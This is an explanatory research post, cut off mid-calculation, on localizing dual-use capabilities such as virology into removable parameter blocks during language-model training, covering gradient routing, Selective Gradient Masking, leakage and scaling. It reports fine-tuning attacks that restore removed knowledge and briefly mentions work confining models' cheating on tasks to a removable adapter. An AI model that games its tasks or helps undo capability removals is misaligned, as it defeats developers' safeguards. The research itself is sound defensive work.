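# Evidence that capabilities can be localized during training in models larger than the small ones tested

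## Removing a capability by confining it during training

Capability localization is a way of training a neural network so that one marked group of its parameters holds most of a chosen capability. The developer can then delete that group after training, which should remove the capability and leave the rest of the network working much as before. Interest in the idea comes mostly from dual-use knowledge. The usual example is virology, which can help one user make a vaccine and another design a pathogen. A developer might therefore want to give a vetted laboratory a model with this knowledge and everyone else a model without it.

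Researchers have tested localization mostly on models far smaller than those leading companies sell. How well the results apply to those larger models depends on how language models learn and how much they cost to train.

### How a language model learns

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Nearly all current models are transformers, which stack many similar layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, a set of artificial neurons that processes each position separately. Localization methods usually set aside some of the MLP neurons, and sometimes attention heads.

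Training starts from random parameters. Suppose the text reads "influenza viruses bind to sialic" and the next token is "acid". The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token: 4.6 if the probability was 1%, 0.7 if it was 50%. An algorithm called backpropagation then computes the gradient, which gives, for each parameter, how much the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. The training program moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

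θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the step size. Pretraining repeats this step over an enormous body of general text. Fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a much smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use fine-tuning to turn a pretrained model into an assistant, and an attacker who has the parameters can use it to try to restore a capability the developer removed.

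An ordinary training update changes parameters throughout the network. Training on a virology paper adjusts the same parameters as training on a recipe or a court ruling, so by the end of pretraining the model's knowledge of viruses is spread across the network and mixed with everything else it has learned.

### Three ways to leave virology out

The most direct method is data filtering. Before pretraining, a classifier picks out the virology documents (the forget data) from the training text, and the developer trains only on the rest (the general data). Because the model never trains on the excluded text, researchers treat filtering as the standard for judging other methods. The model can still predict a fair amount of virology text, because the general data teaches it English and covers cells, proteins and epidemics. Filtering also produces a single model with a fixed set of capabilities.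 Anthropic's plain-language article *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives this as the main drawback, because a developer who wants one version with advanced virology and one without has to pretrain twice.

Post-hoc unlearning starts with a model already trained on all the data. The developer fine-tunes it on a sample of virology text with an altered objective, for instance one that makes its predictions on that text more random, and mixes in general text to protect its other capabilities. This takes little compute and can be decided on after pretraining, but much of the knowledge seems to stay in the parameters. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model of English Wikipedia in several ways, then fine-tuned each version on biology text until its loss matched that of a normally trained model. This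 took 13 million tokens after a leading unlearning method and 85 to 92 million after filtering, depending on how strict the filter was.

An alternative to confining virology knowledge during training is to find the virology parameters in the finished model and delete them. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) cite work in which models pruned this way relearned the deleted concept very quickly. They suspect that identifying the exact sub-network after training is too hard.

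Localization avoids the search by reserving a small block of parameters for virology before training. The whole network is used to predict each labelled virology document, so the block can draw on what the general parameters have learned about English and chemistry. The developer then sets the gradients of the general parameters to zero, so that only the virology block changes. On general text, the general parameters update as usual. Newer variants switch the block off for much of that training so that the general parameters learn to work without it. After training, the developer sets the block's parameters to zero, a step called ablation. Cloud and colleagues named the approach gradient routing because the label on each example determines which parameters its gradient reaches.

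The separation need not be strict. In the main experiment of *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), done at the research company AE Studio with Anthropic, virology text still updated the general parameters about half of the time. More of this sharing makes the full model better at virology but also leaves more virology ability in the ablated model.

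Localization needs the same labels as filtering. It also needs a modified training program and a decision, before training, about which domains to separate and how much capacity to give each. The model is complete, including virology, until ablation. After ablation, the only virology left is what the general parameters picked up. They apparently picked up little in the Wikipedia test, where the ablated model took 92 million tokens of biology to recover, the same as under the strict filter.

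A method closely related to localization pretrains a model on filtered data, then trains a small detachable adapter on virology alone. Roland and colleagues found that it did about as well as their own method when the labels were clean.

### Why imperfect labels matter

A developer with labels good enough to route gradients could use them to filter the data instead, which is simpler. Cloud and colleagues raise this objection and answer that labels seldom cover all the text from which a capability can arise.

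Pretraining sets are so large that developers have to rely on classifiers that need little compute, and harmful passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents. Shilov and colleagues cite a published classifier for hazardous biology that catches 98% of the hazardous documents in its test, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous, and using it means discarding over 8% of the training data. Setting it to flag fewer documents would keep more useful text but also let more hazardous text through.

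A virology document that the classifier misses can update any part of the network, whether the run uses filtering or localization. In a localized run, however, the virology block has already specialized in the subject, so a large part of the update tends to land there anyway. Researchers call this effect absorption, and it is the main technical reason to prefer localization over filtering.

Roland and colleagues tested localization by deleting the labels from half of their training data. They report results as a compute ratio, which is the fraction of its training that a reference model needed to reach the same loss as the restricted model. A ratio of 1 on virology would mean that the restricted model predicts virology text as well as a model trained on everything, and lower values mean better removal. Averaged over the removed domains, the ratio was 0.60 for localization and 0.85 for both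 filtering and the adapter method.

That is a large difference, but the test favored localization in one respect, because the labels were missing at random. A real classifier tends to miss documents that look unlike the ones it catches, and those may also be the least likely to update the virology block. Roland and colleagues list errors of this sort among their open questions. The Wikipedia experiment is somewhat reassuring because its labels came from a real content classifier and localization still gave a better trade-off than filtering, but it used a much smaller model.

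### One training run for several models

With good labels, filtering and localization remove a capability about equally well, so the advantage of localization is mainly that it uses less training compute. Roland and colleagues gave an 800-million-parameter model four removable modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Each module can be on or off, so one pretraining run yields 16 configurations, while filtering would need 16 runs. They compared five of these configurations directly, and filtering used five times as much training compute.

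Unlearning can also produce a full and a restricted model from one pretraining run, because the developer still has the original. But the developer must then store and serve a separate set of parameters for each version, and fine-tuning easily undoes the restriction. With localization, a company could keep the virology module on for a biosecurity laboratory and off for the public, or delete it before releasing a model's parameters publicly. No company is known to do this. Anthropic has not applied the method to any production model and is not sure it ever will.

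### The distance to frontier models

A useful rule of thumb for the cost of training is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and in about twice as many operations when the program computes gradients.

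With a fixed compute budget, a larger model has to train on less text. In 2022, the Chinchilla study by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that loss is lowest when parameters and tokens grow in proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Training with this split is called compute-optimal. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes compute C ≈ 6ND, so setting D = 20N gives C ≈ 120N². A model ten times as large therefore takes about a hundred times as much compute to train.

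The largest published series of localization runs, by Roland and colleagues, follows this recipe at seven sizes. The smallest model has 50 million parameters and took about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations. The largest has 5 billion parameters and trained on 99.4 billion tokens:

6 × (5 × 10⁹) × (99.4 × 10⁹) ≈ 3 × 10²¹

Companies mostly keep secret how much computation they use to train their best models. The research institute Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at approximately 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is about 170,000 times as many as the largest localization run used.

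A lower figure came out in December 2026. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that set new performance records, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. That is at most 4.5 powers of ten more than the localization run. The gap is smaller still for pretraining alone, because the total includes later stages of training, as backslashN points out in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). The disclosure doesn't cover every model, and Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same discussion thread, thinks the largest Claude models probably used more. He reasons from a hypothetical 3 × 10²⁶ operations for one of them, which would be five powers of ten above the localization run. A range of 4.5 to 5.2 powers of ten seems fair for current frontier models.

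The gap looks less extreme in model size. Under the compute-optimal recipe, 10²⁶ operations would train a model with about 900 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens, and 5 × 10²⁶ would train one with about 2 trillion parameters on 41 trillion tokens. A localization test at that scale would therefore need a model about 180 to 400 times the size of the largest in the series. The token counts are realistic, since Construction Physics' *How to Train Your Robot* puts the training data of the biggest models at tens of trillions of tokens. However, frontier models depart from the recipe. Many use only part of their parameters for any one token, and developers often train them on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

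Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that frontier training compute has grown fivefold each year since 2020. If that continues and nobody runs a larger localization test, the compute gap between the largest test and frontier models will widen by 0.7 orders of magnitude each year.

### Four separate questions

Whether localization would work in a frontier model depends on four questions, and a good answer to one does not settle the others.

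Deleting the virology block raises the loss on virology text, but for the removal to hold, the loss must also stay high when someone fine-tunes the ablated model on virology. Roland and colleagues found that the compute ratio on removed domains falls as models grow, which means that a restricted model drops further behind an unrestricted one of the same size. However, larger restricted models are still better at the removed subject than smaller restricted ones. For a developer worried about what a user could do with the model, its absolute ability matters at least as much as how far it trails an unrestricted model.

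Leakage is how much of what a model learns from virology documents that the labels missed ends up in its general parameters, and it may or may not shrink as models get larger. Even if removal works at every size with perfect labels, it could fail in practice, because larger models learn more from each example and a few missed documents might be enough to teach them the capability. The evidence on leakage comes from Shilov and colleagues, who measured it in models of up to 64 million parameters. The largest took about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations to train, roughly a billion times fewer than Grok 4.

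Localization can slow down learning on general text. In the Wikipedia model, the slowdown was 6%. On a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 6% would be 3 × 10²⁵ operations, or ten thousand times the compute of the largest localization run so far.

The experiments by Roland and colleagues span four orders of magnitude in compute, so applying their trends to frontier models means extrapolating further than anyone has measured. They offer a tentative reason to think the trends will continue. A small model improves on virology text mostly by learning English, which general data teaches just as well, while more of a large model's improvement comes from learning virology itself, which a restricted model cannot do. However, some dual-use skills may be so closely tied to general science that no method can separate them at any model size.

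Frontier models also undergo extensive training after pretraining. According to Anthropic figures reported by Radar Digital, three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal capability index. Anthropic uses these models to illustrate how much reinforcement learning can add. Roland and colleagues do not know whether such later training would strengthen or erode the separation between modules.

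## What toy and small language models have shown

Gradient routing, introduced in 2024, is a general way to choose which part of a network learns from which data. Cloud and colleagues tried it on handwritten digits, children's stories and a simple grid game, and then on virology in a language model with 0.7 billion parameters. A year later, Shilov and colleagues returned to smaller models with a better masking method and harder comparisons. Most of what is known about how localization works comes from models of these sizes, because researchers can train them many times with different settings and labelling errors.

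### The masking rule

Backpropagation starts at the loss and works backward through the network. Write G(v) for the gradient at some value v, such as the output of a neuron. That value feeds into later values u, and the program adds up its effect on the loss through each of them:

G(v) = Σ G(u) · ∂u/∂v

Gradient routing puts a weight α on every connection:

G(v) = Σ α(v→u) · G(u) · ∂u/∂v

The developer chooses the gradient weights separately for each training example. Setting every weight to 1 gives ordinary training. A weight of 0 stops the gradient at that connection, so the parameters behind it learn nothing through it. A negative weight reverses the gradient, which pushes those parameters away from what they would have learned from the example. The weights apply only during the backward pass, so they don't change the model's prediction or its loss on the example.

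In practice, Cloud and colleagues put masks on the outputs of neurons in a few chosen layers. This is easy to program, but it turned out to be one of the method's weak points.

### Splitting handwritten digits

The smallest demonstration used an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an image into a few numbers and reconstruct the image from them. This one compressed each image of a digit into 32 numbers. Images of 0 to 4 could update the encoder only through the first 16, and images of 5 to 9 only through the other 16.

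Cloud and colleagues checked the split by training a new decoder to redraw all ten digits from the second half of the encoding alone. Its average error per pixel was 0.08 on digits 5 to 9 and 0.32 on digits 0 to 4, for which it drew nearly the same image regardless of the digit.

Routing produced the split only when the training loss also included a penalty on the size of the 32 numbers, which discourages the network from storing unnecessary information. When the researchers instead trained an autoencoder only on 5 to 9, without the penalty, a fresh decoder could still redraw 0 to 4 from its encoding just as well as 5 to 9. All the digits share the same few kinds of stroke, so a network that can encode half of them can more or less encode the rest. A similar experiment with photographs in 100 categories also produced a split, but the classifier lost a significant amount of accuracy.

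Digits are therefore a useful example of a hard case. When two domains rely on the same features, a developer can still separate them, but has to work against what the network would otherwise learn.

### Removing trees from children's stories

Results in language models were more encouraging. In a 303-million-parameter model, Cloud and colleagues routed a single token, "California", to one dimension of the model's internal state. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that dimension included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had not routed those tokens.

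Their main removal experiment used a 28-million-parameter model and 400,000 short stories written by a language model. Any story containing "tree", "forest" or "woodland", or their plurals, counted as forget data, which came to 20% of the total. The procedure, Expand-Route-Ablate, goes as follows:

1. *Expand.* Add 64 new neurons to the MLP block in each of the first five layers.
2. *Route.* Train the model from scratch on all the stories. On words typical of tree stories, weaken or reverse the gradient to the original neurons in those layers, so that the new neurons do most of the learning.
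3. *Ablate.* Delete the new neurons, then fine-tune on 64 general stories to repair the damage.

How strongly a word is routed depends on how much more common it is in the forget stories than in the general stories. "Tree" never occurs in the general stories, so it is routed at full strength, which multiplies the gradient to the original neurons by −0.75. "Bird" is about four times as common in the forget stories as in the general ones and is routed less strongly. A word like "room" trains the whole network as usual.

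The researchers then hid some of the labels, so the model trained on unlabelled tree stories as if they were general data. Whenever labels were missing, Expand-Route-Ablate raised the loss on tree stories more than filtering did, both before and after each model was fine-tuned on 64 tree stories. With complete labels, the highest loss at first came from representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), a post-hoc method that scrambles a finished model's internal representation of the forget data, but fine-tuning undid most of the increase. Filtering was the most resistant to fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, Expand-Route-Ablate did about as well as RMU once the researchers corrected for its general damage to the model.

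DEMix, another method in the comparison, helps explain why localization still works when some labels are missing. It gives every layer two MLPs, one that runs only on labelled forget stories (those about trees) and one that runs on everything else. Deleting the forget MLP achieved nothing unless every tree story had a label. Unlabelled tree stories went to the general MLP, which couldn't use what the forget MLP had learned and so learned about trees separately.

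In a gradient-routed model, the new neurons are also active on unlabelled stories. They already predict much of the text about trees, so the original neurons have less error to correct and learn less. Cloud and colleagues proposed this as the mechanism of absorption. If they are right, absorption requires the removable block to take part in predictions on unlabelled text.

Routing more data also made the model worse, raising its loss on general stories. In samples from a longer training run, the ablated model continued a story about a kind girl named Lily with "they found the toy under a big, and the boy was very happy". When given an opening about a big oak tree, it soon became ungrammatical. A model trained on filtered stories, none of which contained the word "tree", treated the oak tree as a character called Bob and wrote a fluent story about his trip to buy thread.

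Bob's story reads like the output of a model that doesn't know about trees, while the ablated model's text reads more like the output of a damaged one. Either ignorance or damage can cause a high loss on forget data. Cloud and colleagues also worried that routing had merely suppressed the routed words. In preliminary measurements, the ablated model did worse than the filtered model on the *other* words in tree stories and better on the routed words. This counts against simple suppression, though general damage from ablation could produce much the same pattern.

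### Virology at 0.7 billion parameters

To test a more realistic target, Cloud and colleagues trained a 0.7-billion-parameter model on about 13 billion tokens of educational web text, close to the compute-optimal amount. They added about half of a biology text collection that accompanies WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. They routed just 20 tokens, including "virus", "RNA", "vaccine" and "COVID", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers.

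After ablation, the researchers repaired the model with 32 steps of fine-tuning on general text. They then tried to restore its virology capability by training it for 20 steps on two virology documents, and recorded the lowest loss during those steps.

| | Loss on virology text | Loss on general text |
|---|---|---|
| Before ablation | 2.596 | 2.925 |
| After ablation | 4.283 | 4.864 |
| After repair and retraining | 2.778 | 2.957 |

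Ablation alone harmed performance on general text slightly more than on virology text, so the 80 neurons per layer were clearly also important for much besides virology. Virology suffered more only after the repair, when its loss was 0.182 above its starting point and general loss was 0.032 above. The probability the model gave to the right token was about 17% lower on virology text and 3% lower on general text. Excluding the 20 routed tokens barely changed the increase in virology loss (0.171), so the effect extended well beyond those tokens.

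The comparison was uneven, however. The repair used about 4,000 different passages of general text, while the attempt to restore virology used two documents over and over. The researchers accepted this criticism and repeated the test, retraining on the original mix, which included some of the virology text. General loss returned almost to its starting level, but virology loss stayed roughly 0.1 higher. This is decent evidence that the training had put some virology in the chosen neurons, but weak evidence of removal, since most of the lost performance came back with little effort.

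Cloud and colleagues wrote in the forum post announcing the work that it had taken a lot of tuning. They had to choose which tokens to route, how many neurons to reserve and which learning rates to use, and they thought this might take too many resources to repeat on larger models. In a comment under the post, Alex Cloud put the chance at perhaps 40% that some change of configuration would make localization much more stable and less harmful to the rest of the model. He saw no point in scaling up unless someone found such a change, but if they did, he expected scaling to take fairly few resources because the larger runs would need no more tuning than usual. A useful test might then require a bigger model, more data and a forget domain that made up a smaller share of the text, he added.

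### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov and colleagues, including Cloud, introduced Selective Gradient Masking in December 2025. It is a good candidate for the change Cloud had in mind. The method reserves some attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer as a forget block, and it sorts the training text into three groups instead of two, with a separate rule for each.

| Training text | Forward pass (prediction) | Backward pass (update) |
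|---|---|---|
| Labelled as forget data | Whole network | Forget block only |
| Confidently labelled as general | Forget block set to zero | General parameters only |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | Whole network | Whole network |

The rule for general text addresses the damage seen in the earlier experiments by regularly training the model without the forget block, so the method needs no repair step after ablation.

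Any forget data that the classifier misses ends up in the unlabelled group, where the forget block stays switched on, so absorption can happen. Most of the training data goes into this group. In the experiments, the researchers treated only 10% to 25% of the general text as confidently labelled.

They also moved the mask. Cloud and colleagues had blocked gradients at the outputs of neurons, called activations. Selective Gradient Masking lets backpropagation run to the end as normal and then throws away the gradients that belong to general parameters. The difference is easiest to see in a single MLP block:

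h = f(W₁x)
y = W₂h

Here x is the input, h holds the neurons' outputs, y is the block's output, f is a fixed function, and W₁ and W₂ are the parameters. Suppose the developer tries to keep a virology document from changing the general neurons by setting their part of the gradient at h to zero. The gradient for W₁ passes through h, so those neurons' input weights don't change. But the gradient for W₂ is the gradient at y multiplied by the value of h, and this masking changes neither. The document therefore still updates the general neurons' output weights, and knowledge of virology gets into parameters that ablation will not remove.

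The same mask also distorts learning in the forget block. Suppose general neurons in layer 4 take input from a virology neuron in layer 3. The virology neuron's correct update depends partly on how those layer-4 neurons respond to it. A mask on their activations removes this information, so its update reflects only part of its effect on the loss. If only parameter gradients are discarded, the forget block receives the same gradient as in ordinary training.

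This made a large practical difference. When Shilov and colleagues used the older version on Wikipedia, the model's final losses were about equal to those of a filtered model one-fifth of the way through training. They also tried versions of the new method that left some shared parameters, such as the output weights, unmasked. These versions had better general loss but did worse than plain filtering for the same amount of biology knowledge removed.

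### Spanish stories

The cleanest test of labelling errors used a 64-million-parameter model trained on 1.2 billion tokens of children's stories in English and in Spanish translation, with Spanish as the forget domain. The forget block had one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons in each layer.

Shilov and colleagues knew the language of every story, so they could move any share of the Spanish into the unlabelled group and measure the effect. After ablation, a model may give Spanish words probabilities far below chance, which produces a high loss even if it still has some knowledge of Spanish. To account for this, the researchers trained a simple correction to the output of each ablated and filtered model before measuring its loss, using one number per token in the vocabulary.

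With perfect labels, filtering removed Spanish at least as well as localization did. When some Spanish was unlabelled, localization removed more at every error rate tested. The filtered model learned Spanish quickly from even a few missed stories. With 1% of the Spanish missed, the localized model was almost as poor at Spanish as a model trained only on English. Its English was also somewhat worse than the filtered model's, but localization still removed more Spanish when checkpoints with equal English loss were compared.

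A wider sweep also varied how much English the classifier mistook for Spanish. The advantage was greatest when the classifier caught between 40% and 80% of the Spanish. Gradient measurements in this model fit the absorption account, since Spanish text mostly updated the forget block even when no mask was applied.

### Biology in Wikipedia

The Wikipedia experiment was harder than the one on stories in two languages, where the languages shared few words and the labelling errors were mild because the missed stories were a random sample. Shilov and colleagues trained their 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens and used Wikipedia's own topic classifier to label each article with a single subject. Biology articles, 3.7% of the tokens, were the forget data. The researchers didn't add labelling errors because the labels already contained some. For example, an article filed under medicine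 can contain plenty of biology.

The experiment compared localization with two data filters: a weak one that removed biology articles, and a strict one that also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so those trained on filtered data spent more steps on the remaining articles.

The ablated model had a higher biology loss than either filtered model. On neighbouring subjects, it did worse than the weak-filter model but better than the strict-filter model. It had apparently learned some medicine and chemistry from articles that the strict filter removed, while retaining less of their biology than the weak-filter model did. Absorption should produce this pattern with realistic labels, and I think it is the most useful result in the paper.

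Localization and filtering differed only modestly on biology. The researchers estimated that the compute ratio was about 0.01 for localization and 0.04 to 0.05 for the filters, so filtering had already removed nearly everything this measure can detect. They found the same pattern when they removed articles on the military and warfare instead. They also checked whether a few extremely improbable words were inflating the average loss, and found that the loss had risen across biology text in general.

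In the main configuration, the model was already poor at biology before ablation, with a compute ratio of about 0.15. Biology articles could update only one attention head and 64 neurons per layer, which was evidently too little to learn the subject well. The main Wikipedia result is therefore closer to an error-tolerant form of filtering than to a way to switch biology knowledge on and off. A looser configuration, with a larger block and some shared parameters, had a ratio of 0.70 before ablation and 0.12 after, so it removed less biology knowledge than either filter.

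### Bringing the biology back

Shilov and colleagues tested relearning in these models by fine-tuning all the parameters on an equal mix of biology and other articles. The table gives the number of steps each model needed to regain a normal biology loss.

| Method of removal | Steps to recover |
|---|---|
| RMU (post-hoc unlearning) | 50 |
| Weak filter | 325 |
| Strict filter | 350 |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 350 |

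Each step contained about 260,000 tokens of biology. Over 350 steps, that adds up to roughly two-thirds of all the biology in the training set, so this much training largely teaches the subject again.

The localized model may have recovered slowly because it was slightly worse on general text after ablation, and a worse model might be slower to learn anything. The researchers tested this by comparing it with earlier checkpoints of the filtered models, from step 8,500 of 9,689 for the weak filter and step 8,000 for the strict one, where general loss was about the same as the ablated model's or a little higher. The ablated model recovered in about as many steps as the weak-filter checkpoint, and it stayed ahead of the strict-filter checkpoint only for about the first 100 steps. Its biology loss also fell faster at the start than the weak-filter checkpoint's, which suggests that ablation had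 left some of the knowledge easy to recover.

General degradation explains some of the result, but not all of it. Localization resisted relearning about as well as an ordinary filter and several times better than RMU, though the paper reports only one RMU configuration.

### How far the small experiments reach

These experiments show that localization can work in a language model, and that it removes more than filtering does when some of the forget data is unlabeled. This advantage over filtering held for tree stories, Spanish, biology and military history, under two versions of the method, though the two research teams shared members.

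The domains were easy to tell apart, however. A keyword is enough to identify a story about trees, and Spanish is recognizable at a glance. Biology in an encyclopedia is harder to identify, but removing all of it is still simpler than removing what helps someone make a pathogen more dangerous while keeping what helps someone design a vaccine. The digit experiment shows what can happen when two domains draw on the same features. Cloud and colleagues expected such entanglement to increase the downsides of localization, and thought the approach was most likely to fail because those downsides were too large.

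The forget data was also plentiful, making up 20% of the tree-story data, about 60% of the tokens in the bilingual experiment and nearly 4% of Wikipedia. Shilov and colleagues say that even the Wikipedia share is probably higher than the share in real training data. Absorption depends on a forget block that has already learned something. None of these experiments tested what happens when hazardous text is a hundred times rarer. The block might then take much longer to specialize, which would give the general parameters more time to learn from missed documents.

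All of the language-model results are measured by loss, because models this small do too poorly on tests such as WMDP for the scores to be informative. A high biology loss shows that a model predicts biology articles badly, but it gives little indication of whether a capable model could still help with a laboratory procedure. The 254-million-parameter model could not have done that even before ablation. Evaluations of larger models have not yet resolved this. Anthropic notes that those of the 2026 method by Roland and colleagues also measure next-token prediction, not performance on real tasks. A model with a high loss might also still be able to use the missing information if a user pasted it into the prompt. Filtered models have this weakness, and Shilov and colleagues expect localized ones to have it too.

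Finally, the language models were dense, meaning that every parameter is used for every token. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer has multiple MLPs and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The router could send unlabelled virology text to general experts instead of the removable ones, much as happened with DEMix. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, a paper from October 2026, does work with mixtures of experts.

 

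*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a method that finds the experts that hazardous text activates more often than general text does, copies them, weakens the originals and then trains the model to route hazardous text to the removable copies. Because the method starts from an existing model, it doesn't show whether localization would work in a mixture of experts during pretraining. The largest models trained with gradient routing so far have 8 and 32 billion parameters. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned them to confine cheating on tasks to a removable adapter, so this work doesn't test localization during pretraining either.

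## Whether leakage shrinks as models grow

When a classifier misses some virology text, the ablated model's knowledge of viruses depends on how much of that text's content ends up in the general parameters. Shilov and colleagues found that this leakage fell as their models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. If the trend continued, labeling errors could do less harm in a frontier model than in a small one. However, the amount of forget data grew along with the models, which alone could have reduced the measured leakage.

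### How absorption works

Suppose a model has already trained on many labelled influenza papers, and only the virology block could learn from them. Some neurons in the block now respond to influenza text and raise the probability of the words that usually come next. The model then trains on an influenza paper that the classifier missed. The whole network predicts the paper's text, and no mask stops the general parameters from learning from it.

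The general parameters still learn less from this paper than they would in an ordinary run. One reason is that the block already predicts much of the text, which is the mechanism Cloud and colleagues proposed for the tree stories. The gradient that enters the network at each position depends on how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer. The gradient for the correct token's output score has size 0.9 if the model gave that token a probability of 10%, and 0.1 if it gave 90%. A better prediction therefore shrinks the update to every parameter in the network.

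The block also receives a larger share of the remaining update. The gradient for a neuron's output weights is the gradient at the layer's output multiplied by the neuron's activity, so influenza text changes the output weights of strongly responding neurons most and leaves those of inactive neurons unchanged. Training on the labelled papers has made the block's neurons respond more strongly to this text than other neurons do, and each missed paper that updates them strengthens that response.

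Ward and colleagues call the first effect "inoculation" and reserve "absorption" for the second. The pretraining papers use "absorption" for the combined result, and their experiments don't separate the two effects.

A forum post, *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, describes the block as a path of least resistance, provided it is large enough to hold the knowledge. The model can look up a dangerous fact there, so it gains little by storing a second copy elsewhere. One commenter doubted that the knowledge would stay in the block, because gradients also flow backward through it into earlier layers, which could learn to do part of its work. The commenter put a 63% chance on a localized network learning noticeably more of the unwanted behavior than a filtered one, then realized that the post was describing finished experiments, which had favored localization. Selective Gradient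 Masking does still let gradients from unlabelled text flow through the block into earlier layers.

### Evidence from gradient sizes

Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption directly in their 64-million-parameter model of English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the forget domain. They took a version trained with perfect labels, ran test stories through it with all masks off, and computed a relative gradient norm for each story:

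|∇θ| / |θ|

The measure is the size of the gradient for a group of parameters divided by the size of those parameters, computed once for the forget block and once for the general parameters.

As the theory predicts, Spanish stories produced much larger gradients in the forget block than English stories did, and larger gradients than the same Spanish stories produced in the general parameters. In the general parameters, English gradients were only slightly larger than Spanish ones, and the two distributions overlapped heavily.

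Gradient size alone would lead one to expect that the general parameters, which remain after ablation, had learned a good deal of Spanish from unlabelled stories, yet the ablated models were poor at it. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the updates also matters, for example because updates that point in different directions partly cancel. They leave this question for later work, so the gradient measurements do more to explain why the block learns Spanish than why the rest of the network doesn't.

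The measurement also says little about early training, when the block has not yet specialized and leakage is probably at its worst.

Ward and colleagues looked for the same pattern when they fine-tuned small models to confine cheating to an adapter, but the gradient norms did not separate strongly, and they call their evidence for absorption weak. They also made one useful comparison in a 32-billion-parameter model. In one version, they trained the removable adapter on labelled cheating, then froze it while the rest of the model learned from unlabelled examples. A frozen adapter can make the unlabelled examples less surprising, but it can't take up any of the update. It did worse than an adapter that kept learning, which suggests that absorption in the narrow sense contributes something, though they trained each version only once.

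### What leakage measures

To calculate leakage, Shilov and colleagues ask how much forget data an ordinary model would need in order to become as good at the forget domain as the ablated model. Let G be the general data, K the labelled forget data and U the undiscovered forget data. The localized model trains on all three. The researchers then train a series of ordinary models on G plus increasing amounts of forget data, and look for the amount F at which

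forget loss of the ordinary model trained on G and F = forget loss of the ablated model

leakage = |F| / |U|

The vertical bars stand for the amount of data. Matching the losses exactly would take too many training runs, so the researchers interpolate between the two nearest ordinary models. A leakage of 0 means that nothing the model learned from the undiscovered text remains after ablation. A filtered model trains normally on everything its classifier missed, so its leakage is always 1.

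In the case they describe in most detail, they hid the labels of 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens. The ablated model then matched an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens:

965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.0067

The ablated model learned about as much from 150 missed tokens as an ordinary model learns from one. At other error rates up to 40%, leakage in this model was between 0.005 and 0.02.

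These values may somewhat understate leakage. To keep the comparison between model sizes simple, the researchers left out the correction for below-chance probabilities that they used in their main Spanish results. Without it, the ablated model can appear to have seen less Spanish than it did.

### The trend from 8 to 64 million parameters

Shilov and colleagues repeated the measurement at four sizes. At every error rate, the larger models leaked less. They set aside one attention head and 64 MLP neurons per layer in each model, so the trend can't be due to larger models reserving a larger fraction of their neurons. The fraction actually fell. (The block did gain parameters, from roughly 110,000 to 1.2 million, because the larger models have wider layers and more of them.)

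Other things changed with size too. The last column below follows from the published vocabulary size and layer widths.

| Model | Training steps | Share of MLP neurons in the forget block | Share of all parameters in embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8M | 3,989 | 12.5% | 83% |
| 18M | 9,204 | 6.3% | 72% |
| 34M | 17,484 | 4.2% | 57% |
| 64M | 33,120 | 3.1% | 40% |

The embeddings are the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. Spanish has many tokens that English lacks, so the researchers let all Spanish text, including the labelled stories, update the embeddings, and they kept the embeddings after ablation. Some of the measured leakage may therefore come from labelled text. This would plausibly matter most in the smallest model, which consists largely of embeddings, and could explain part of the drop in leakage as models grow.

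The difference in training steps is a bigger concern. Every model used the same batch size, so the largest trained on 8.3 times as much text as the smallest. If the mix of languages stayed the same, that text also included 8.3 times as much Spanish.

### A toy calculation

The following calculation is a deliberately crude model of how the amount of forget data could affect measured leakage, and it doesn't come from any of the papers.

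Treat knowledge of the forget domain as a single quantity that should reach 1. The shared parameters hold r of it and the removable parameters hold f, and the model predicts with r + f. Each token of forget data reduces the remaining error, 1 − r − f, by updating whichever parameters it is allowed to. Labelled tokens update only f. A share u of the tokens is unlabelled and updates r and f equally. With n as the number of forget tokens so far and k as the speed of learning, the average rates of change are

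df/dn = k(1 − r − f)
dr/dn = uk(1 − r − f)

The shared parameters always learn u times as fast as the removable ones, so r = uf throughout. Once training has supplied enough data for r + f to reach 1,

r = u / (1 + u)

With u = 0.2, the shared parameters end up with 0.17 of the knowledge, and further data does not change this.

Now measure leakage in the same way as Shilov and colleagues. Suppose an ordinary model learns 1 − exp(−kn) from n tokens. It reaches u/(1 + u) after ln(1 + u)/k tokens, which is a fixed number. But leakage divides that number by the amount of undiscovered data, uN, where N is all the forget data:

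leakage = ln(1 + u) / (kuN)

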